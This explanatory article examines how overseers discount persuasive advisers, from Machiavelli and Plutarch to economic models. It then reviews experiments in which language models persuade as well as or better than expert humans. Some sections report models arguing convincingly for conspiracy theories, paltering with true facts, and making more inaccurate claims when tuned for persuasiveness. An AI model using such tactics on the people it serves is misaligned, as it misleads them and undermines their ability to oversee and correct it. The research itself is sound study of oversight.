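# Overseers' scepticism towards AI advisers more persuasive than any human

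## How rulers and managers guard against persuasive advisers

An overseer is a person who must judge an adviser's claims or work and can approve, reject or correct them. Examples include a minister reading a civil servant's brief, a manager weighing a consultant's plan, and a patient deciding whether to have the operation a surgeon recommends. Economists call this role the "principal". The adviser supplies the claims, arguments or recommendations. Until recently the adviser was another person, but now it is often a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

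Overseers consult advisers who know things they do not, which also makes the advice hard to check. This matters mainly when the two sides want different things. In *Disclosure*, Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman (2014) reviewed research on laws that require sellers and professionals to publish information. They observed that legislators tend to impose such laws where one side knows more than the other and also has interests of its own. For example, a patient whose doctor tells her she is ideally suited to a clinical trial has no realistic way to find out whether the doctor believes it or is hoping for a referral fee.

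People in charge have long protected themselves against human persuaders by doubting interested parties, asking someone else and watching for flattery. By 2026, language models had out-persuaded champion debaters and professional canvassers in text conversations. Whether each habit still protects overseers depends on what they have to know for it to work.

### Advice to princes

Two old texts describe the habits well. Niccolò Machiavelli's *The Prince*, written around 1513, has a chapter on choosing ministers and another on avoiding flatterers. The Greek writer Plutarch wrote the essay *Quomodo adulator ab amico internoscatur* ("How to tell a flatterer from a friend") around AD 100, and Frank Cole Babbitt translated it into English in 1927.

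Discounting means giving a claim less weight because its source would probably have argued for it even if it were false. Machiavelli offers a test that he says never fails. A servant who thinks more of his own interests than of the prince's, and seeks his own profit in everything, will never deserve trust. To apply this test, the overseer must know the adviser's aim. A prince who knows that his general wants a war can discount the general's reports of the enemy's weakness. If he does not know what the general wants, he cannot tell which reports to doubt, or in which direction. Machiavelli also advises the prince to change the servant's aim by honouring and enriching him, and by showing him that he depends on the prince, until he has little to gain from a change of master.

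Machiavelli recommends seeking more than one opinion in the chapter of *The Prince* on flatterers. A prince should pick a few wise men and allow only them to speak the truth to him, and only on matters he raises. He should question them about everything, separately and together, and then make up his own mind. Machiavelli contrasts this with the Emperor Maximilian, who asked nobody's opinion and told the men around him nothing of his plans. They still swayed him, because they objected as soon as they saw the plans in motion and he was pliant enough to give way. As a result, he undid one day what he had done the day before.

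A second opinion helps an overseer only if it comes from an independent source. Machiavelli never states this condition, but questioning counsellors separately has little point without it. Two counsellors who have agreed on a story, or who both heard it from the same informant, in effect give the prince a single opinion. Machiavelli also warns that several counsellors will each pursue their own interests, and that a prince who is not wise himself will not know how to reconcile them. Economists have since asked when advisers with competing interests offset each other's bias.

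Plutarch's essay is about spotting flattery, which requires the overseer to recognise the tactic. He argues that self-love makes people vulnerable to it. Everyone is already his own greatest flatterer, so he gladly welcomes anyone else who confirms what he would like to believe. A hanger-on who praises the host's dinner is easy to see through, but the dangerous flatterer is sober and busy, takes part in everything and does not seem to flatter at all. Plutarch recommends testing a companion who might be a flatterer. The overseer can propose something absurd, or make senseless corrections to the companion's writing, and see whether he applauds. The overseer can also pretend to have changed his mind about a friend or plan and see whether the companion does the same.

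Much of the essay, though, is about how flatterers avoid recognition. With a man who prides himself on being downright and shuts his ears to compliments, the flatterer asks for advice, and goes away declaring that he has received "the word of authority". King Mithridates fancied himself a physician, so his companions let him cut and cauterise them. Where a victim thinks that honest friends are the ones who criticise, the flatterer criticises. Plutarch describes him raging about a badly placed piece of furniture, a haircut or a neglected dog, while he says nothing to a man who is insulting his wife and squandering his money. Any sign of honesty that people generally rely on is worth a flatterer's while to copy. (Chief executives have subordinates with the same incentive.)

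Plutarch also warned against the opposite mistake of rejecting friends along with flatterers. He compares telling them apart to cleaning wheat mixed with wild seeds of the same size and shape, where a fine sieve keeps both and a coarse one lets both through. An overseer who rejects everything that resembles flattery will reject friends too, since friends also give praise. Plutarch suggests testing a friend as one tests a coin, before the moment of need.

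These safeguards assume that the overseer can tell good advice from bad. Machiavelli sorts minds into those that understand by themselves, those that can appreciate what others have understood, and those that can do neither. A prince with the second kind of mind could not have thought of a good plan himself, but he knows good from bad when he sees it, so his servant "cannot hope to deceive him". Machiavelli concludes that good counsel, whoever gives it, comes from the prince's wisdom. This protection holds only while bad advice looks worse than good advice to a competent listener. An adviser who could make the two look alike could deceive such a prince, however well the prince understood the adviser's motives.

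### Cheap talk

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows why an overseer cannot simply work out how far an adviser leans and correct for it. In the paper's model, a sender knows a number that the receiver does not, such as the true cost of a project. The sender reports on it to the receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. The receiver cannot check the report, and the sender faces no penalty for a false one. Economists call this kind of communication "cheap talk".

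In a simple example, a department head knows how much money her department will need next year, anywhere from nothing to £1 million, and a director sets its budget. The director wants to grant exactly what the department needs, but the department head wants £100,000 more than that. If he believed her figures, she would overstate the need by £100,000. If he subtracted £100,000 from every request, she would overstate it by £200,000, he would learn to subtract that, and so on, so he cannot rely on any exact figure she gives him.

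A vague report can be credible even when a precise one is not. Sobel and Crawford proved that in equilibrium (where neither side gains by changing its behaviour, given how the other behaves) the sender divides the range of possible figures into intervals and reports only which interval contains the truth. Suppose every figure from zero to £1 million is equally likely and both people dislike errors in proportion to their square. The department head can then credibly report "under £300,000" or "over £300,000", and the director sets the budget at the middle of the range she names, £150,000 or £650,000. If she needs exactly £300,000, she would like £400,000, which is halfway between the two budgets, so she is indifferent between the reports. If she needs less, she prefers the smaller budget, and if she needs more, the larger one, so she has no reason to lie about the range.

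How much the adviser can convey to the director depends on how far apart their preferences are. If she wanted only £10,000 too much, she could credibly distinguish seven ranges. If she wanted £250,000 too much, she could convey nothing, and the director would do best to ignore her. Crawford and Sobel showed, under some further assumptions, that the receiver does better on average as the two sides' preferences become more alike. Machiavelli's advice to enrich the minister makes sense on these terms, because a minister who wants nearly what the prince wants can tell him more.

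The result also means that an overseer must know the size of an adviser's bias, as well as its direction, to discount the advice well. The overseer should listen closely if the bias is £10,000 but stop listening if it is £250,000. An overseer who misjudges the size will either discard usable information or see precision in figures that have none. The receiver in Crawford and Sobel's model avoids these mistakes because he knows the sender's preferences exactly and reasons correctly from them, whereas real overseers often have to guess both the direction and the size of the bias.

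### Assuming the worst

Some advisers can prove what they tell the overseer. Milgrom's *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008) reviews the theory of "persuasion games", in which sellers influence buyers with information they can verify. The seller may leave things out but may not lie. In one example, a furnace salesman shows a customer a chart on which one model costs less over its lifetime than some of the competing models she has considered. The chart may be accurate, but a suspicious customer will ask about the competing models it leaves out.

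Economists have shown that such suspicion can prevent an adviser's bias from doing any harm. Suppose furnaces come in five grades of efficiency, A to E, and any seller can produce a certificate of the grade. Sellers of A furnaces show theirs. Buyers then take a missing certificate to mean B or worse, on average about a C or D, so sellers of B furnaces gain by showing theirs too. The same reasoning then leads C sellers and D sellers to show theirs, until only E furnaces lack a certificate and buyers can infer every furnace's grade. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts developed the point in 1986 in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*. A decision-maker facing a single interested party can learn everything that party knows by interpreting each gap in its case in the way least favourable to it.

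The argument depends on several conditions, however. Claims must be verifiable, with some penalty for false ones, or the E seller can print an A certificate. The decision-maker must know which way the adviser leans, since otherwise they can't tell what "the worst" is. Loewenstein and colleagues, who trace the argument to papers that Milgrom and Sanford Grossman published in 1981, add that the listener must know what information the adviser could have revealed, and must infer that anything missing is bad news. They call these assumptions unrealistic. They also mention that a seller may have strategic reasons for keeping quiet about good news, in which case assuming the worst is a mistake.

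Their evidence suggests that people often overlook missing information. Film studios sometimes release a film without showing it to critics first because they expect bad reviews. Audiences ought to infer this, yet such films at first do better than films that critics saw in advance and mostly panned. Before nutrition labels became compulsory in the United States, makers of the fattier salad dressings left them off, and their sales fell once the law required labels. If shoppers had already assumed the worst about unlabelled bottles, the labels would not have put them off.

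Whether a claim is verifiable also depends on the listener's time and resources. Loewenstein and colleagues contrast a restaurant's calorie count, which a laboratory can check, with a doctor's professed opinion, which nobody can. Many claims in an adviser's report fall between the two. An overseer with a week and a library could check a statistic about foreign tax rates, but for one who must decide by noon, the statistic is close to cheap talk. The protection that Milgrom and Roberts describe therefore shrinks as an adviser produces checkable claims faster than the listener can check them.

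### Persuasion knowledge

Consumer researchers have studied the kind of recognition that Plutarch taught. Marian Friestad and Peter Wright thought that theories of persuasion had left out what the targets themselves know. Their paper *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (1994) describes how people learn about persuaders' goals and tactics, and how they use that knowledge to cope with attempts to persuade them. Persuasion knowledge in this sense is a listener's awareness that someone is trying to persuade them, and by what tactics. *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025) describes it as consumers' literacy in common marketing tactics, together with their assumptions about what marketers hope to achieve.

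Recognising a persuasion tactic changes what a remark is evidence of. A customer who hears that only two seats remain on a flight takes this as information about the flight. Once she has learned that booking sites use scarcity to hurry people, she takes the same sentence as information about the site. Friestad and Wright named this the change-of-meaning principle. This defence takes a busy person little effort because she does not have to check how many seats remain, but it can lead her to dismiss a claim that is true.

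Manika, Gregory-Smith and Papagiannidis, in *The influence of prior knowledge structures on website attitudes and behavioral intentions*, list the model's three kinds of knowledge as persuasion knowledge, topic knowledge, which concerns the subject under discussion, and agent knowledge, which concerns the persuader. The older defences fit this scheme quite well. Discounting draws on agent knowledge, and Plutarch's traps draw on persuasion knowledge. Machiavelli's prince who can tell good counsel from bad has topic knowledge, and a prince who lacks it seeks a second opinion.

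*Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), a meta-analysis, reports that in most results persuasion knowledge leads people to resist more and to judge the marketer's actions less favourably, though the findings vary considerably between studies. But *Beyond Skepticism*, a paper in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, presents four studies in which people who drew on their persuasion knowledge found the seller more credible. Someone who knows sellers' tricks can also notice when a seller is not using them.

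These findings don't show that people who think less of a seller judge the seller's claims any better. A customer who lowers their trust in every claim by the same amount is more suspicious but no better at telling true claims from false ones. This knowledge of persuasion tactics may also not carry over well to unfamiliar persuaders. People acquire it from those they have met, mostly advertisers and salespeople, so they find little to recognise as a tactic when an adviser relies on ordinary argument, with reasons, figures and a civil tone.

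### How much to discount

Calibrated scepticism is discounting that matches how often this adviser's convincing arguments are in fact wrong. A small calculation shows what it demands. Suppose an overseer hears 1,000 claims from an adviser and that half of them are true, so that before hearing any argument the overseer should believe each claim with probability 0.5. When a claim is true, the adviser argues it convincingly 90% of the time. Write *f* for the share of false claims that the adviser also argues convincingly. By Bayes' rule, after a convincing argument the overseer should believe the claim with probability

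(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × *f*).

An adviser of middling skill might make a convincing case for 30% of false claims (*f* = 30%). The overseer then hears 450 convincing arguments for true claims and 150 for false ones, and belief should rise from 0.5 to 0.75. If a more skilled adviser can make a convincing case for 80% of false claims, the overseer hears the same 450 arguments for true claims but 400 equally good ones for false claims, and belief should rise only to 0.53. An overseer who still assumes 30% will raise belief to 0.75 and be overconfident by 22 points. This happens without the overseer becoming more gullible, because the old discount is too small for the new adviser.

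| Share of false claims argued convincingly | Correct belief after a convincing argument | Correct belief after an unconvincing argument | Share of convincing arguments that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.13 | 25% |
| 80% | 0.53 | 0.33 | 47% |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |

An unconvincing argument is also weaker evidence against a claim when it comes from the gifted adviser. It should lower belief in the claim to 0.13 if the middling adviser makes it, but only to 0.33 if the gifted one does, because the gifted adviser rarely argues poorly for a false claim.

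The overseer may also not notice the change. The share of claims that arrive with a convincing argument rises from 60% to 85%. An overseer who is sure that *f* is still 30% can only conclude that the adviser is now right more often. They would calculate that about 92% of its claims are true, and that a claim with a convincing argument has a 0.97 probability of being true. The overseer would therefore mistake greater skill in arguing for falsehoods for greater reliability. To find the real value of *f*, the overseer has to learn afterwards which claims were false and check how good the arguments for them had seemed.

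At *f* = 90% the adviser argues true and false claims equally well, so a convincing argument is no evidence either way and the overseer should stay at 0.5. This overseer cannot be misled by eloquence, but also gains nothing from what the adviser knows, because the arguments don't distinguish the 450 well-argued true claims from the 450 well-argued false ones.

How much an overseer loses by ignoring an adviser depends on the adviser. Suppose the overseer gains one point for approving a true claim, loses one for approving a false claim, and gets nothing for a rejection. Over the 1,000 claims, approving whatever the middling adviser argues convincingly earns 300 points, all of which a total sceptic, who approves nothing, forgoes. With the gifted adviser, the total sceptic forgoes 50 points, and none if *f* = 90%. If approving a false claim loses two points instead of one, the overseer should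 approve a claim only when belief in it exceeds two thirds. The middling adviser's convincing arguments justify that much belief, and approving the claims they support earns 150 points. The gifted adviser's arguments do not, and an overseer who still assumes *f* = 30% will approve those claims anyway and lose 350 points.

Rejecting all of an adviser's advice is sensible if the adviser can argue convincingly for any conclusion, but it loses useful advice if the adviser's arguments are still more convincing when their conclusions are true. Loewenstein and colleagues warn of this loss with the example of a sick patient who learns of a doctor's conflict of interest and stops seeing the doctor at all.

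## What experiments from 2023 to 2025 found about belief change

An overseer can't correctly discount a model's arguments without knowing how often the model argues convincingly for something false. Few experiments between 2023 and 2025 measured that. Most measured the persuasive effect, which is the change in a listener's stated attitude or choice compared with a control group, usually in points on a 0 to 100 scale. Newer models have since replaced nearly all the models tested, so the effect sizes are now mostly of historical interest. The findings about how the models persuaded people may stay relevant for longer.

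### Written arguments

In April 2024 the AI company Anthropic published a study comparing how persuasive arguments by its Claude models and by people were. Esin Durmus led the research, which covered 28 topics such as online content moderation and ethical guidelines for space exploration. Each generation of Claude was more persuasive than the one before. There was no statistically significant difference in persuasiveness between the human arguments and those of Claude 3 Opus, then the company's most capable model.

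Durmus's team chose topics on which few people hold settled views, so the result is weak evidence about firm convictions. The human writers were ordinary participants, and readers could not object to an argument and get a reply. The lack of a statistically significant difference also does not prove that the model and the people were equally persuasive.

*Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (2024) reports a survey experiment on ten policy issues with 25,982 American adults. Larger models were more persuasive, but with diminishing returns, and the researchers expected the persuasiveness of single messages to reach a ceiling soon. Their forecast did not cover conversations, in which a model can respond to the listener's objections.

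### Talking people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

Psychologists had long thought that evidence does little to shift belief in conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that the evidence used in earlier attempts was too weak or too general. They recruited 2,190 believers, who each told OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo about a theory they found credible and the evidence for it. The model then tried to rebut that evidence. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, as did belief in unrelated conspiracy theories to some extent, and the effect on the original theory lasted at least two months.

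A 20% fall would take someone from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale, so they would still lean towards believing the theory. Thomas Costello said "It's not a miracle cure" in Axios' *Chatbots can chip away at belief in conspiracy theories* (2024). But the effect does seem to come from the arguments, because people who chatted with the model about something else hardly changed their minds. *Just the facts*, a follow-up with 1,297 people, varied the conversations in eight ways, and the effect persisted through most of the changes.

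*Science* attached an expression of concern to the 2024 paper in June 2026. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the paper and the analysis code had applied the screening criteria differently, and a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. The researchers reported these problems themselves. They say the corrected results match the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size, and they have deposited a correction archive of the data. *Science* was still evaluating the new results when it issued the notice, and no finished correction seems to have appeared by early December 2026. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the findings in two independent experiments. The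 main result therefore looks safe, although some exact figures may change.

A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims in this experiment as true and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. People persuaded by its arguments were therefore usually right to change their minds. The study showed that a model could argue well for true claims, but did not show whether it could argue equally well for false ones.

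*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could strengthen as well as weaken belief in conspiracy theories, in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the analysis kept only people whose belief in it started between 25 and 75 out of 100. The researchers randomly assigned them to a model that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. A fact-checking model classed 91% of the theories as false. The first three experiments used versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

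| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change in belief when it argued against | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | +11.9 points | −12.9 points | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 points | −11.0 points | 5.9% | 4.0% |

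In the first two experiments, the model moved people about as far towards a conspiracy theory as away from it. Listeners were no warier of the model when it argued for the conspiracy. In the first experiment, people who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the arguments as stronger (4.1 out of 5, against 3.8 for the case against it) and said they had learned more new information. They rated the model as no more biased than the other group did, and their trust in AI rose by more. This may be partly because participants had chosen theories they half believed, so the model that argued against the theory was also contradicting them.

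Very large changes in belief were a better sign that the model had argued for the truth. In the same experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against the theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. If the two groups are the same size, about 70% of the people who moved that far had heard the case against the theory. But most people moved less than 40 points, and for them the average effects give little reason to think that a persuasive conversation was truthful.

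The instruction to be accurate cut the conspiracy-promoting effect by roughly two thirds and left debunking about as effective as before. Some of the effect remained because a model can also mislead with true statements, by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Psychologists call this paltering. The furnace salesman palters when he shows an accurate chart that omits the better furnaces, and an overseer who checked each of his claims separately would find nothing wrong. The safeguard also depended entirely on the researchers, who controlled the model's instructions. An overseer who does not write those instructions cannot tell from the conversation whether they require accuracy.

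After people were told that the model had misled them and a second conversation corrected its false claims, their belief fell below where it had started. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew who had been misled and could correct them at once. Some newer models also refuse to mislead people when asked, as GPT-5.2 almost always did.

### The largest experiment

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* in *Science* in December 2025. Their three experiments involved 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements about an issue, typically chatted with a model for about nine minutes, and then rated the statements again. The model was told to argue for a particular position. The persuasive effect was the difference between these participants'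 final opinions and those of a control group that had no such conversation.

A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people 2.9 points more. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

The researchers randomised the model, its training and its instructions, so they could compare what each contributed. Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, with a gain of 1.6 points for a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Post-training, which shapes how a model behaves after it has learned from a large body of text, could matter more. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be equal in size.

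Hackenburg and colleagues also tried post-training models specifically to persuade. They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change a listener's mind. The persuading model then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the listener saw only the one predicted to be most persuasive. This method, which they call reward modelling, added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point effect of two freely available Llama models. It made the smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points. Training the Llama models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations produced no significant gain. Across all comparisons, post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%.

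The instructions made a difference of up to 27%. A model that the researchers simply told to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, and one that they told to supply plenty of facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Instructions drawn from the psychology of persuasion did less well. Two of them did worse than the simple instruction: moral reframing, which ties a position to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's views before arguing. (Personalisation, or fitting the message to the individual listener, added less than half a point.)

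The best explanation seems to be claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation, whether or not they are accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points, and claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between conditions. However, the researchers randomised the instructions, not the number of claims. An instruction to use facts could also change the length or tone of a reply, which may account for some of the gain.

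This result makes it harder for a listener to rely on persuasion knowledge. People can learn to recognise the tactics of Plutarch's flatterer and the booking site with two seats left. But the most effective tactic in this experiment was to give a lot of relevant facts, which an honest expert would also do.

### More claims, less accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues also checked 466,769 of the models' claims. GPT-4o extracted the claims, and a version of it with web search scored each one from 0 to 100 for accuracy. Overall, 81% scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The share of accurate claims from the March 2025 version of GPT-4o fell from 78% under other instructions to 62% when it was told to use facts. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72%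 in another. Reward modelling lowered the accuracy of the Llama models by about 2 percentage points. The more persuasive version of GPT-4o was almost 13 points less accurate than the other.

The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to make things up, its accuracy fell slightly and it became no more persuasive. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims had no detectable extra effect once the analysis controlled for the total number of claims. David Rand, one of the senior researchers, explained in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that a model that has to supply a huge number of facts will eventually run out of good ones and use worse ones. If he is right, a model could mislead an overseer a good deal without anyone having asked it to lie.

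The researchers estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions at 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed with the model's position. These conversations contained an average of 22.5 checkable claims, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, in the study's average conversation. A listener therefore heard about seven inaccurate claims instead of one. In a conversation of the usual nine minutes, a new claim arrived every 24 seconds, and spending even two minutes checking each one would have taken another 45 minutes. Few people could have done that in the time available, so for most listeners the claims were close to assertions they had no way of checking.

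To validate the automated checks behind the accuracy figures, two professional fact-checkers assessed 198 messages, and their scores agreed closely with the automated ones (a correlation of 0.84). But all of those messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, as Hackenburg and colleagues explain in the earlier preprint. The checks may have been less reliable for models that make different kinds of mistakes.

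Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested newer models in two experiments in August and November 2025 with 19,145 people. The first reused the instruction to supply facts, which did not make the models more persuasive overall. The instruction slightly helped Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 but hurt OpenAI's GPT-4.1, whose effect on the share of people taking its side fell from 17 percentage points to 13. Making many factual claims is therefore not a dependable sign that a model is persuasive, and an overseer who watched only for heavy use of statistics could miss a model that persuades in another way.

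### Voters

*Nature* published related experiments on elections in three countries in the same month. Science News reported that more than 2,300 Americans talked for about six minutes in late summer 2024 with a chatbot that supported either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Those whose chatbot supported the candidate they opposed moved roughly two to four points towards that candidate on a 100-point scale. A weaker effect remained a month later. In Canada and Poland, before the 2025 elections, the equivalent shift was about 10 points.

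The models again relied mainly on facts and evidence, and in all three countries those supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, according to the abstract in *AI political persuasion papers in Nature+Science*. The bots seldom changed how people planned to vote. The political scientist Lisa Argyle told Science News that a bot changes how warmly people feel about the opposing candidate but not how they view their own. For an overseer, a change of attitude matters only if it is large enough to change a decision.

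### Were the models better than people?

Neither the *Science* nor the *Nature* experiments included human persuaders, so they could not show whether a person would have done as well. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined studies that had directly compared language models with people. The search covered papers up to May 2025 and found seven that met the criteria, with 17,422 participants and 12 separate estimates.

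On average, the experiments found no difference in persuasiveness between the models and humans. Hedges' *g* (the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples) was 0.02 in favour of the models, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. On a 100-point attitude scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, a *g* of 0.02 would be half a point.

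The estimates behind that average vary a lot, and about 76% of the variation reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the model, the format (a single message or a conversation) or the topic explained the variation. None did by itself, but together they explained 82% of it. Compared with people, models did better in conversations than in single messages, and better on health than on politics.

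Twelve estimates are too few to support much of this, and the researchers warn that the combined analysis may overfit, meaning it may describe chance features of these particular studies. One result looks suspicious because it ranks the older GPT-3 models as more persuasive than GPT-4 when format and topic are held constant.

The average also includes old models, with five of the 12 estimates coming from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Seven came from single messages, the format in which models later proved weaker. A *g* of 0.02 is a reasonable summary of what researchers had published by mid-2025, but a poor guide to how persuasive a newer model is in conversation. Chen and colleagues found that August 2025 models were more persuasive than a political advertisement. Chatbots arguing for immigrants' access to cheaper college tuition raised support by 20 percentage points, while a campaign video of 30 to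 60 seconds raised it by about 14. The video was much shorter than the conversations and could not respond to viewers, so this comparison tests chatbots against what campaigns actually use, not against a skilled person in the same chat window. Live contests with expert persuaders followed in 2026.

### Who was listening

Nearly all the listeners in these experiments were paid participants from online survey platforms. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their sample did not represent the British population, but say that weighting it by age, sex and education made little difference, and that effects among online workers tend to track effects in national samples. This is a good answer to the worry that the participants were unlike the rest of the public, but it doesn't show that a minister or a hospital manager would respond in the same way to advice about their own decisions.

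Hackenburg's participants received a fixed fee whatever they came to believe. If a claim about housing policy misled them, they lost nothing, so they had little reason to check it. An overseer who will answer for a bad decision has more reason to be careful, and may know the subject better. But overseers usually consult an adviser because they need help, and they may have to decide quickly. It is hard to predict which of these differences matters more.

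The outcome also differed, because most participants moved a slider, while an overseer has to approve or reject something. Suppose an overseer approves a plan only when they are at least two thirds confident in it. An adviser who raises their confidence from 62% to 68% gets the plan approved, while one who raises it from 40% to 55% does not, despite the larger shift. An average shift in points does not measure how many people would cross such a threshold.

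These political and conspiracy experiments also gave people little chance to learn how reliable their adviser was. Most of the volunteers had one conversation, and those who heard the case for a conspiracy learned only after giving their answers that the model had misled them. A manager who works with the same consultant for a year, by contrast, sees some confident predictions fail and can adjust how much to trust the consultant.

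## Frontier models against champion debaters and professional canvassers

Experiments up to mid-2025 had found that language models and people were equally persuasive on average. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested frontier models, roughly the most capable then available, in live text conversations against much stronger human opponents than earlier experiments had used. Kobi Hackenburg had also led the 2025 *Science* study that linked persuasion to claim density. Most of the new experiments reused the instruction that had worked best in that study, which was to supply facts.

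The team ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026 and preregistered them, publishing its plans before collecting the data. In total, 6,923 people took part as listeners in 18,978 conversations.

### The contest

In the first three experiments, listeners from the survey platform Prolific rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy. Software then paired each listener with a person arguing for the position, a model arguing for it, or a control model that chatted about something neutral. The researchers did not tell listeners whether their partner was a person or a model. The two sides took turns, typically for 14 minutes, and listeners then rated their agreement again. The persuading models were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

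The human persuaders ranged from random members of the public to professionals. One group had qualified through a four-round online persuasion tournament. The elite debaters had competed at world championships. They chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised on real listeners for about an hour and a half and could win bonuses of £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They earned £140 an hour, received the issues a week ahead and also competed for cash prizes.

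| Human persuaders | Number of people | Models' lead in persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 5.9 points |

The canvassers moved listeners by 6.9 points compared with the control group, but the models in the same experiment moved them by nearly 13. The models' lead over the elite debaters depends somewhat on the analysis, and rises to 6.0 points when Hackenburg and colleagues compare the debaters only with models from the same experiment.

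The models also won over more opponents. Among listeners who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group of persuaders.

The researchers also estimated each person's effect, in case a few individuals were far more persuasive than average. None of the 318 estimates exceeded the models' average of 13.9 points. (There are more estimates than people because 43 debaters returned for a later experiment.) Debaters held only about 18 conversations each on average, too few to measure one person's skill precisely, but their results varied no more than chance would produce. To be cautious, the researchers still assumed a standard deviation of 0.7 points between debaters. On that assumption, even a debater three standard deviations above the debaters' average would exceed it by only 2.1 points and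 would still be less persuasive than the models.

The 43 returning debaters could use a coaching tool to practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past performance and see what the AI would have written at key moments. The models still led by 4.1 points. The comparable lead before coaching was 6.0 points, so coaching may have helped a little, though the two figures come from different experiments. Coaching did not make the debaters faster. They sent an average of 54 words after 95 seconds before coaching and 59 words after 110 seconds afterwards. An unrestricted model sent 294 words in less than a second.

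### Speed, length and the number of claims

To find out whether this difference in output explained the models' lead, the researchers made some of the models write at human speed and length. They could impose the delay directly, but the models followed instructions about length only loosely. Some kept writing too much and others too little. The researchers therefore set a new target each day:

target = (*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*)

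Here *E* is the debaters' average message length, *p* is the share of the planned sample already collected, and *M* is the model's average length so far. The debaters averaged 51 words. If a model had averaged 57 words halfway through, its target for the next day would be (51 − 28.5) / 0.5 = 45 words, to offset the longer messages in the first half. The restricted models ended up averaging 55 words, after a delay of 92 seconds.

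These models were 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted ones and about as persuasive as the coached debaters. The unrestricted models therefore seem to have led because they wrote more. The tie is still striking, because a model writing no more than a person does was as persuasive as a champion debater who had trained against it. The experiment changed speed and length together, so it is unclear which mattered more. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that long, instant replies may have left listeners less time to think of objections.

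Their preferred explanation is claim density. An unrestricted model made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, while a restricted model made about 12. The restriction also lowered listeners' ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned, by about 12 points each on a 100-point scale. Ratings of how well understood they felt and how enjoyable the conversation was fell by only 6 or 7 points. Listeners also rated the restricted models as more human-like.

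Across 13 groups of persuaders, both human and AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. This evidence is weaker than the 89% figure suggests, because there were only 13 averages and the groups also differed in other ways, but the pattern held among the human groups alone. After adjustment for the number of claims, people were 0.9 points less persuasive than the models, or 1.4 points more persuasive when the restricted models were included. Neither difference was statistically significant. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. The models used fewer emphatic words than people did, so confident wording did not explain the models' lead.

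The human persuaders also did no better when they took a more personal approach. In 71% of their conversations, they reported relying more on stories, the listener's values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones they built around information, and the models outperformed them by 6.0 points.

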